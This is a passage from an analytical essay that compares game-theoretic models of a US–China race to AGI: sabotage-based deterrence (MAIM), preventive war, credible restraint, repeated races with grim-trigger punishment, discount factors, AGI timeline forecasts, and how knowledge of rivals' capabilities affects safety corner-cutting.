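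Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this reasoning circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. This is less of a problem if states can learn enough by spying. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, so a well-resourced government can probably learn a lot without permission. But its estimates may be wrong, and a mistake could start a war.

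MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but an earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Would sabotage only delay the project?

MIRI expects sabotage to slow a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Malware that destroys hardware would have to work on different machines run by different organisations. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Mazarr adds that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

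Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is more fragile. The largest data centres are so big and produce so much heat that a country could not easily put them underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

The threat of a short delay is a weak deterrent. Suppose a state values winning now at 100 and restraint at 60, and each year of delay reduces the value of winning by 10 percent. The state will still try to win unless it expects sabotage to delay it by about five years or more.

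Even a delay of a few months may be valuable to the saboteur. If Westmark is six months ahead of Norland, sabotage that delays it by seven months takes away its lead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States and China are probably only months apart. But to benefit in this way, the saboteur must keep developing its own AI, and Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China does so while sabotaging American projects. He thinks China would more likely offer to restrain its own project in return for an American slowdown.

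Sabotage can therefore be worthwhile for the saboteur without deterring its rival. Both countries may then sabotage each other and keep racing. MIRI reports that this has often happened in tabletop exercises. Hendrycks and Khoja would count even a slower race as progress. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

### Does retaliation deter the saboteur?

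Mazarr argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. During the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM requires states to be permanently ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who attacked it. The saboteur only has to stop a project it considers threatening, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. This explains how sabotage could work without the threat of retaliation that MAD relies on, but not why a state would risk sabotaging a country that, unlike Iran, can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

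With the numbers from the first case of the two-period model, Norland attacks only if k is below 0.33. Suppose a nuclear war would reduce Norland's payoff by 10, or ten times the prize in one period. A 3.3 percent chance of nuclear war would then cancel the gain from attacking, even if the attack has no other downside.

Norland will risk much more to attack if it thinks its survival as an independent state is at stake. If the second-period prize is worth 10 instead of 1, attacking is worth 7 − k and peace is still worth 1, so Norland will accept up to a 60 percent chance of nuclear war. Delaney likewise argues, without numbers, that China would take large risks to preserve its sovereignty.

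A state can begin with the less dangerous steps on the escalation ladder. Delaney's version runs from cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage through assassinations of researchers and missile strikes to nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics across the country. He considers each step much less likely than the milder ones before it. Hendrycks and Khoja value the ladder because every step shows how serious a state is and gives its rival a chance to back down. But a cyberattack may cause only a short delay, and the attacks most likely to stop a project are also the most likely to start a war.

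Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China launches attacks that delay American development by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down | about 60% |

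The product is about 25 percent, which Delaney gives as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But by his definitions, the attacks in the second row already cause a six-month delay, so the chance of that delay is 42 percent, and 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down. Both figures leave out the most successful form of deterrence, in which the United States never races and China never has to attack. Delaney mentions this possibility but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

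The threat of sabotage could also encourage states to hurry. Mazarr argues that a state would gain by reaching superintelligence before its rival attacked, because it could then block the attack. With Rehman and Mueller, he warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack whether or not anyone adopted Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). That is fair, but it doesn't show that threatening sabotage would make war less likely than the promise not to attack that Mazarr recommends.

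### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest want to weaken the motive for preventive war by making a strong state's promises more credible. In the first case of the two-period model, Norland would not attack if it could count on receiving 14 percent of the second-period prize. Patell and Guest want the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling." They argue that this would serve American interests because even a war the United States won would be very damaging. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the rivalry stable, even though this made them less suited to winning a nuclear war.

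The argument uses the theory of costly signals. A rival cannot directly observe whether the United States is restrained or aggressive, so it looks for a signal that an aggressive state would not send. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 50 by overriding its rivals' interests and lose 10 in reputation by breaking a public promise of restraint (the numbers are illustrative). It can make the promise, wait until it is dominant, and then break it for a net gain of 40. A restrained state would make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from it. For the promise to be informative, the penalty for breaking it must be greater than 50.

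Accepting a loss in advance doesn't solve this problem, because an aggressive state would also accept a loss of 10 today if this kept its rivals from attacking until it could gain 50.

Finding a large enough penalty is difficult because AI makes the state that made the promise richer and more powerful. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial after explosive economic growth. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they may have no way to punish a country that dominates them. American voters might not punish their government for breaking a promise either, especially if they benefited.

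A government's intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Suppose a rival is 90 percent sure that the current American government is restrained, but sees a 30 percent chance that a restrained government will become aggressive or be replaced by an aggressive one. Ignoring the chance that an aggressive government becomes restrained, the rival can be only 63 percent sure that the American government will be restrained later. Dominance itself might cause the change, since no leader has ever held that much power.

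The United States has the most difficulty reassuring a rival that is certain of American dominance. Suppose a rival will attack if it sees more than a 30 percent chance that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and abuse it. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, the United States has to convince it that the chance of abuse is below 30 percent. Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 60 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 70 percent chance that the United States will get it. The chance of American dominance is then 42 percent, and the rival will hold off as long as it thinks the chance that a dominant United States would abuse its power is below 71 percent. A rival that expects American dominance to be temporary is also easier to reassure, because the United States has to keep its promise of restraint only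 until the balance of power changes again.

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling difficult or impossible. Delaney describes one in which the United States would build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a system without this rule. If the United States could not break its promise, no penalty would be needed to deter it from doing so. But a rival would have to be sure that the rule worked and that the United States had no other system without it. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. Even Patell and Guest think that, if dominance is certain, credible restraint may require both a major policy effort and technical breakthroughs.

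### Surviving an attack

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that depends less on trust. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI without trying to win the race or slow it down.

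In the two-period model, the two parts of this strategy discourage different attacks. More resilient data centres make a rival's attack on the United States now less likely to succeed. The ability to counter AI-enabled weapons leaves the United States better off if the rival gets AGI first, so it has less reason to attack the rival.

Burdette and Demelash also favour dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no single attack could cripple an AGI project. Mazarr would combine similar measures with formal promises by both superpowers not to attack each other's AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, warn against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that anyone who wants MAIM to work should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can spy on a project and disrupt it with malware has less need to launch missiles at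 it.

Based on the two-period model, timing appears to explain part of this disagreement. Suppose Norland has a 70 percent chance of defeating Westmark today and would still have a 60 percent chance in the next period. With k = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, an attack is worth 1.13 and peace up to 1.36, so Norland can do better by waiting. If Westmark starts a hardening programme that will reduce Norland's later chance to 10 percent, peace is worth at most 1, and Norland attacks before the programme is finished. If the hardening is already complete and Norland's chance today is only 10 percent, an attack has negative value. Hardening is therefore safest if a state completes it before its rival sees the project as a threat.

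## How does the value placed on the future change the result?

In most of these models, a state acts now and faces many of the consequences later, so its best choice depends on the discount factor δ, which is close to 1 for a patient state. A patient state has more reason to keep an agreement when breaking it brings a quick gain and a delayed punishment, and more reason to launch a preventive attack when the costs come first and the benefits later. The chance h that AGI arrives in a given round also matters, because it affects how much time is likely to remain for punishment or reward.

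### A race that ends when AGI arrives

Abraham and colleagues extend their one-shot game to a race with many rounds. In each round, the two countries choose whether to hold back or accelerate. With probability h, AGI arrives and they receive the payoffs of the one-shot game. Otherwise, each collects an interim return from ordinary AI progress, and they play another round. This return is v₀ if neither country accelerates, v₂ if both do, and v₁ for a country that accelerates alone.

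If the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries know which round is the last, repetition does not help. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both accelerate then. That leaves no way to punish cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. When the end is uncertain, each country can promise to hold back until the other accelerates and then to accelerate permanently, a strategy called a grim trigger. In the common notation, RAND's condition for this threat to maintain restraint is

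K + ((1 − h)/h)(v₀ − v₂) > h(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (1 − h)(v₁ − v₂).

The left side is what a country loses by setting off a permanent race. It loses K when AGI arrives and earns lower returns until then, for (1 − h)/h rounds on average. The right side is what it gains in the round before its rival reacts. If AGI arrives in that round, the country has a better chance of winning, and if not, it earns one round of extra returns.

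This example uses A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and K = 1, the payoffs that made the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's illustrative interim return is 1 if both hold back, 0.5 if both accelerate, 1.5 if it accelerates alone and at most 0.5 if it is left behind. The table applies RAND's formulas to these returns. The last column adds a separate discount factor, which the RAND game does not have.

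| Chance of AGI per round (h) | Value of holding back | Value of breaking the agreement | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.00 | 10.56 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 8.33 | 7.35 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 7.00 | 6.80 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 6.25 | 6.61 | None is high enough |

Greater patience can sustain restraint when h is fairly high, but if h is above about 59 percent per round, even a country that does not discount the future at all will break the agreement.

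Without the threat of retaliation, a country with these payoffs would accelerate at any h, because accelerating alone yields a higher payoff both before AGI arrives and when it does. RAND also considers a case where the slower pace brings better interim returns. If accelerating alone yielded 0.5 instead of 1.5, perhaps because customers avoided rushed systems, both countries could hold back without any threat if h was below 45 percent.

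In this example, most of the effect comes from the shared danger, although RAND emphasises the interim returns. If all the interim returns are zero, the condition becomes h < K/((0.5 − x)(A − B)), or h < 62.5 percent. A country that breaks the agreement gains 1.6 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, while the race that follows reduces its payoff by K whenever AGI arrives.

A round is therefore best understood as the time a rival needs to discover cheating and respond. The limit is a 62.5 percent chance of AGI per year if that takes a year, but 62.5 percent per month if it takes a month. In the second case, states could still show restraint even if AGI were almost certain to arrive within the year.

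This is too optimistic, because a country that accelerates for a month in RAND's game improves its odds during that month only. If AGI has not arrived by the end of it, the two countries are level again, whereas in reality a month of secret work would leave the cheater with a lead. RAND also assumes that h stays the same from round to round and does not depend on how fast the countries go.

### Why punishment loses force near the end

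RAND's Sytsma and Moon study a similar repeated race in which neither state can directly observe whether the other is complying. Each has to rely on evidence from its rival's domestic oversight, which the states choose before the race begins.

Sytsma and Moon find that the shared danger deters some cheating, because a state that cheats may expect to suffer from the risk it creates. But it does not deter a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first. Deterring that state requires detecting and punishing the cheating, and the threat of punishment weakens as the rivals come to believe that AGI is near.

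The RAND payoffs above can illustrate both findings, although this calculation is not Sytsma and Moon's. Suppose that in each round a rival has some chance of detecting secret acceleration, and that detection sets off a permanent race.

| Chance of AGI per round (h) | Chance of detection needed per round, if K = 1 | K needed if nobody can detect cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6.1 |
| 30% | 35% | 2.8 |
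| 50% | 73% | 2.1 |
| 80% | Even certain detection is too weak | 1.7 |

When AGI is far away, fairly poor inspections are enough, because a cheater that escapes detection this year will probably be caught before it matters. At h = 50 percent, AGI may arrive before the inspectors have another chance to catch the cheater.

The last column moves the other way. Far from AGI, a cheater collects extra returns for many rounds before it faces the danger, so only a very large K deters it. As AGI approaches, fewer of these returns remain, and a smaller K is enough. Inspections therefore matter most for states that think the danger is modest. Two governments that are both convinced K is large have less to fear from each other's cheating near AGI's arrival than the weakening of punishment suggests.

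A rising h can also undermine an agreement long before AGI is near. Suppose both countries put h at 20 percent this year and expect it to jump to 80 percent next year and stay there. If h stayed at 20 percent, they could easily maintain restraint. But both know that they will race next year whatever happens, so neither can be punished for racing now, and each gains 0.52 by starting immediately. The same reasoning applies in a game with a known last round, except that here the countries rely on a forecast instead of a fixed end date.

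According to Sytsma and Moon, once AGI appears imminent, only penalties or rewards tied to what happens after AGI may still deter cheating. With the payoffs in the first table, a country gains 0.36 by breaking the agreement at h = 80 percent, so a guaranteed penalty of 0.4 after AGI would be enough to deter it. But the penalty would be hard to enforce against a country that AGI has just made much stronger, which is the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. Sytsma and Moon want states to develop such arrangements early, while ordinary punishment can still reinforce them.

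The other recommendations concern the first stage. States should treat computing registries, licences, facility audits and incident reports as part of their national security, and should invest in ways to prove compliance without exposing secrets. A state might also help its rival pay for oversight, because whether an agreement is possible depends on the side that finds transparency more burdensome.

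A secret head start does accumulate in the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). Two governments pause AI development, and one may secretly resume. The follower starts six months behind. If it cheats on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress came from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If it waits two years before cheating, it needs only 5.7 months, because both sides keep adding computing power during the pause.

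In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond in time. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is then enough to deter cheating. Reaching that chance takes more than twice as much monitoring if the follower needs 5.7 months rather than 12. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the price of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months.

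The payoffs are illustrative, but the mechanism is a problem for any long pause, such as the five-year one between the United States and China in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Gan leaves out discounting within the pause and notes that including it would require even more monitoring, because being caught late would hurt the cheater less. However, in this calibration the follower overtakes the paused leader but still reaches the final milestone second once the leader restarts. The follower therefore has a reason to cheat only if it values a temporary lead in itself.

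### When patience favours attack

In the two-period model of preventive war, with w1 = 0.7, w2 = 0.1 and k = 0.2, attacking before Westmark completes AGI is worth 0.7(1 + δ) − 0.2 to Norland, and peace is worth at most 1. Norland therefore attacks only if δ is greater than about 0.71.

Counting only today's prize, Norland expects 0.5 from war but could get the whole prize peacefully through concessions. War is worthwhile for Norland only because it also brings a 70 percent chance of tomorrow's prize, which Westmark would get if there were peace. An impatient government would put little weight on tomorrow's prize, so it would accept the concessions and leave the problem to its successors.

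The threshold depends on how long the effects of war last, and patience favours attack only when the benefits of war outlast its costs. If the winner would keep the prize in every later period, instead of one, Norland would attack at any δ above 0.42, so a lasting advantage can tempt even a rather impatient government. But if war did damage of 0.2 in both periods, an attack would be worth 0.5(1 + δ), which is never more than 1, and Norland would not attack however patient it was.

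A higher chance that AGI arrives soon makes an agreement to hold back harder to sustain and a preemptive attack more likely. Greater patience also makes an attack more likely, but it makes an agreement easier to sustain. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.95 and Westmark might complete AGI before the second period. If it does not, Norland keeps its military advantage and can still demand half of the next prize. Under these assumptions, Norland attacks only if it thinks Westmark's chance of completing AGI is above 65 percent. A working agreement to hold back would lower that chance, so patience is most dangerous between states that have no such agreement.

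### Can the danger itself make people impatient?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, derive the discount factor from the chance of surviving to enjoy the future. In a given year, let m be an individual's chance of dying and M the chance that humanity dies out. A selfish person's discount factor is (1 − m)(1 − M). For someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, and whose family stays the same size, it is 1 − M, because new births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

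Suppose a person's own risk of death, m, is 2 percent. If the risk of human extinction, M, rises from 1 to 10 percent, the selfish person's discount factor falls from 0.97 to 0.88 and the altruist's from 0.99 to 0.90. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people will become less willing to invest in preventing extinction if they come to believe it is more likely. Their willingness depends on the risk they believe in, which may be very different from the true risk.

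The paradox applies to some kinds of prevention more than others. If people value every year of human survival equally, the expected future is 1/M years, which is 100 years at an M of 1 percent and 10 years at 10 percent. A measure that reduces the risk by one percentage point for a single year is therefore worth about ten times as much in the safer world. But a measure that permanently reduces M to 0.1 percent extends the expected future to 1,000 years in either world, so it is worth slightly more in the dangerous world, where it adds 990 years rather than 900. Growiec and Prettner accept a similar exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk in future years.

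An agreement to hold back from AGI is meant to be such a measure. Much of the danger comes from racing itself, and if a state treats that danger as K, a loss it can help to prevent, it has more reason for restraint as K grows. Only risks that would remain under the agreement lower the value a state places on the future. If these amounted to 10 percent a year, δ would be 0.9, and the highest h at which the RAND example allows restraint would fall from 59 to 53 percent. Valuing the future less would discourage preventive war too, but background risk would have to exceed 28 percent a year to stop Norland from attacking.

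*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an earlier paper by Growiec and Prettner, takes impatience as given and calculates how much consumption a benevolent planner would give up to avoid extinction, using rates of time preference from 0.2 to 5 percent a year. The planner would give up more if it were more patient or if AI made the economy grow faster. A patient planner would give up a substantial share of consumption even when the risk of extinction seems almost negligible.

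Tan calls this work complementary but says that the shared danger does not affect a state's decision to deploy, however patient the players are (the "cancellation effect"). That is true if the rival will deploy the moment a state hesitates, because the catastrophe would then come at the same time whether or not the state deployed.

If waiting would delay the catastrophe, K does not cancel, and the decision depends on both K and δ. Suppose Tan's payoffs apply with V = 3, a cost of 1 and an 80 percent chance that the system is safe, and the rival would deploy a year later. At K = 20, deploying now is worth −2.6 and waiting is worth −4δ, so a state deploys if δ is above 0.65. At K = 200, it deploys only if δ is above 0.965. A state with a δ of 0.95 would therefore deploy at K = 20 but wait at K = 200, because delaying the larger catastrophe by a year is worth more than the expected net prize.

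### What could justify a discount factor?

Economists' estimates of how people and markets value the future differ widely. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by 33 percent a year on average (a yearly discount factor of about 0.75) and were less patient about health than about money. Models of whole economies usually use about 5 percent (a factor of about 0.95).

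In the RAND example with one-year rounds, the choice between these discount rates moves the highest h that allows restraint from 43 to 56 percent. The choice can also reverse the result for preventive war. If Westmark will complete AGI in one year, Norland attacks at either rate. If Westmark will take two years, the second prize is worth 0.57 today at the higher rate and 0.91 at the lower, so Norland attacks only at the lower rate.

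Experiments measure how individuals choose between small sooner and later rewards for themselves, often over a short time, so a cabinet deciding about war may not behave like the average participant. People's choices also vary with the setting. One study that Growiec and Prettner cite found that people surrounded by natural landscapes were more patient than people in cities.

Market interest rates partly reflect impatience, but they also reflect inflation, the risk that a borrower will not repay, and expected growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, so lenders may demand high interest even if they care about the future as much as the present. If investors expected AGI to produce explosive growth, interest rates could rise without anyone becoming less patient. There is also no market price for national independence ten years from now.

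Ethical arguments lead to much higher discount factors. If a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live, the main reason to discount it is that they may never live at all. Growiec and Prettner's planner discounts this way, with a long-run discount factor of 1 − M when population is constant. If M, the extinction risk, is 0.1 percent a year, the discount factor δ is 0.999.

That is an argument about how governments should choose, and it is little evidence of how they do. It would also change the other numbers in the model. Someone impartial enough to count future people equally should presumably count foreigners equally too. One country's gain from beating another would then be largely offset by the other's loss, so A − B would matter much less. In the two-period model, an impartial planner would never choose war, because who gets the prize would be irrelevant and the fighting would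 only destroy things. An analyst who sets δ by counting future people equally, but values the prize only for its benefit to one country, may not be describing any real government.

Leaders may place less value on the future if they care only about their time in office. An American president serves a four-year term and can win only two elections, while China removed its presidential term limit in 2018. If a leader has a 25 percent chance of losing power each year and cares about nothing that happens afterwards, that leader's δ is 0.75, about the same as in the experiments. A fixed departure date also brings back the problem of the known last round, because a president in the final year could break an agreement and leave a successor to face the retaliation.

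Terms in office measure how long leaders are likely to hold power, not how much they care about what follows. Leaders may care about their reputations, parties or countries, and officials who outlast them may enforce old commitments. China's lack of a term limit is therefore weak evidence that its government is more patient than the American one. Even if it were more patient, the models do not establish whether patience would make it more restrained or more likely to attack.

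A state's conduct would be better evidence of how much it values the future, but different motives can lead to the same conduct. A government that spends heavily on a project with distant benefits may be patient, or it may fear a rival or want to create jobs before an election. The model also requires each government to know the other's δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) calls common knowledge of the exact discount factor "undoubtedly a strong assumption" even for repeated games in general. Without a better measure, it makes sense to try a wide range of values for δ and see whether the conclusion changes.

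### What could justify an arrival chance?

Analysts can at least compare h with forecasts, but these have changed quickly in 2026. *AGI Timelines*, a newsletter article, reported that in February the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that AGI would arrive in 2031, and that a quarter of forecasters expected it within eighteen months. If the chance of AGI arriving were the same every year, the first figure would imply an h of about 13 percent a year and the second at least 17 percent. These values differ because the forecasters do not share the RAND game's assumption that the chance is constant.

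The AI Futures Project has revised its estimates several times. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also acknowledged a serious weakness in their original method, which extrapolated from the length of tasks AI can complete. Nobody knew how long those tasks would have to be before coding was fully automated.

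By November, the forecast timeline was much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather use only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The group changed its view after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

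Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the shift is reasonable but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the extrapolations behind these forecasts, citing data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

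The forecasters' figures, taken as annual values of h, range from about 13 percent to more than 50 percent. Restraint in the RAND example is easy to maintain at 13 percent, but above 50 percent it is close to failing or has already failed, depending on δ. The disagreement among forecasters therefore affects this example more than changing the discount rate from 5 to 33 percent does.

The range is partly due to people forecasting different milestones, which Mowshowitz warns is common in discussions of timelines. An automated AI researcher is not yet AGI in the sense used here, although it might produce AGI soon afterwards. h should refer to whichever of the two first makes a cheater's lead impossible to reverse. If automated research would make that lead permanent, the time left for punishment ends when the automated researcher arrives.

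The models depend on when the two governments expect AGI, but forecasts measure the beliefs of the people surveyed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. If Washington expects AGI next year and Beijing expects it in ten years, Washington has much more reason to break an agreement, and a survey average of five or six years doesn't match either government's view.

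The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, so its estimate of h applies to a race. An agreement might lower h. In the RAND example, both countries race when h is fixed at 70 percent. But if h is 70 percent when either country accelerates and 30 percent when both hold back, restraint is worth 8.3 and breaking the agreement is worth 6.6, because holding back gives each country more rounds of peaceful returns. In that case, two governments that expect AGI within a year could still keep an agreement, provided they made it early enough to postpone AGI and neither was too impatient for the prize.

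## How does secret knowledge about progress change the result?

A government's forecast of when AGI will arrive depends partly on how far its rival has got, which rivals usually try to hide. Secrecy can lead a state to race against a rival that is far behind, or to attack a weapons project that does not exist. But it can also keep two evenly matched states from finding out how close they are, which may make both safer.

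### Three levels of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, short report 2013, journal article 2016) began the formal modelling of AI races. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI works as intended with probability s. If it does, the winner gets A = 1 and every other team gets B. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

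Armstrong and colleagues call the gap A − B "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that takes no precautions adds 1 to its score, which is a small advantage if capabilities range up to 4 but decisive if they range up to 0.5.

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

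| What each team knows | Safety level (never above 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ/(n(A − B)) |
| Only its own capability | c/(1 + (n − 1)(A − B)) |
| Everyone's capability | The leader chooses its lead divided by (A − B) |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, because they rarely win and so seldom lose anything by being careless. When everyone's capability is public, the size of the lead limits how much safety the leader can choose. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the laggard can overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. Overtaking is then worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, while losing is worth only 0.3. If the leader chooses 0.4, overtaking and losing are both worth 0.2, so the laggard has no reason to lower its safety further.

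The next table gives the risk of disaster with two teams, calculated from the report's formulas.

| Enmity (A − B) | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that does not know whether it is strong or weak would often gain nothing by cutting corners, since it would win or lose the race anyway. Armstrong and colleagues say that danger grows with knowledge, but they note exceptions such as the fourth row, where enmity and μ are both low and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

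When μ is high, public knowledge is more dangerous because close races are more common than races with a weak winner. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, there is a 6 percent chance that both teams are below 1 and a 44 percent chance that they are within 1 of each other.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 8 to 19 percent if capabilities are public. If they are private, the risk falls from 2 to 0.5 percent, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, since splitting teams up would help only if they could forget what they knew about each other.

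The report compares AI research in 2013 to the setting in which teams know nothing, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. That analogy is much weaker for developers who can watch each new model improve on the last. For them, the useful comparison is between private and public knowledge.

### When a lead does not guarantee victory

In the Armstrong model, the smallest advantage is enough to win for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but give luck a role. There are two states, and a state wins with probability

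1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where its lead is the difference between its own c − s and its rival's. The number m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning at m = 1, 73 percent at m = 10 and 99 percent at m = 50. Roussel and colleagues use the same formula, with technological uncertainty σ in place of 1/m.

Decisiveness is low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when the new technology is the next step on a known path. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what a bomb required, and the United States greatly increased its spending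 on it.

States that know nothing about progress choose a safety level equal to the one in the Armstrong formula divided by a number between 0 and 1, which rises with m. With A − B = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, values the paper uses, their risk of disaster is zero at m = 4, 11 percent at m = 10 and 20 percent in a perfectly decisive race.

If each state knows only its own capability, it chooses

s(c) = ∫ F(t)^(A − B) dt / F(c)^(A − B),

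with the integral running over all values of t up to c, and again never more than 1. F(c) is the chance that a state with capability c would beat a randomly chosen rival that took equal care. As in the older model, stronger states are more careful.

If both capabilities are public, equally capable states each choose a safety level of 2/(m(A − B)) or 1, whichever is lower. Unequal states have no such simple formula, but their safety levels can be computed numerically from the paper's payoffs. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster for A − B = 0.9.

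| Leader's advantage in capability | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 9% |

Publishing capabilities therefore makes states compete less if it reveals a wide gap, but leads them to cut corners to get ahead if it reveals that they are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that with A − B = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. As luck becomes more important, level states that know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, since a little corner-cutting no longer settles the race. States that don't know each other's capabilities change their behaviour more slowly, because a weak state still fears that it is behind.

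Openness is most dangerous when races are decisive but not perfectly so. When m is infinite, the Armstrong formulas give the same risk for public and private knowledge in this example, about 49 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a condition under which public knowledge is more dangerous in that limit, but it appears to contain an error. At an enmity of 1, the condition requires μ to be above 3, but in the older model's table public knowledge is already more dangerous at μ = 2. Changing a cube in the condition to a square makes it agree with the Armstrong formulas.

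Both models assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Suppose instead that the loser's system matters equally to overall safety. In a perfectly decisive race with the same parameter values, states that know nothing about progress then choose a safety level of 0.44 instead of 0.8, and the risk rises from 20 to 56 percent. They choose less safety because a state's caution slows only that state, while both states share the benefit. This version fits AI better if the losing state's system could also escape control.

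Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take more care when a disaster would harm them more, whatever they know about each other. The harm from a disaster, K, cancels out in Tan's model but not in this one, because a state that wins by cutting corners may cause a disaster that a more careful rival would have avoided.

The paper illustrates its results with four historical races.

| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
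|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme (low risk) | American and Soviet long-range missiles (high risk) |
| Capabilities public | The space race after Sputnik (high risk) | States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (low risk) |

These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are weak evidence for the model. The researchers chose cases that fit, and each has other explanations. For example, states may have joined the treaty because of American security guarantees, and the loser of the space race risked embarrassment more than disaster.

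### Secret progress and the rush to deploy

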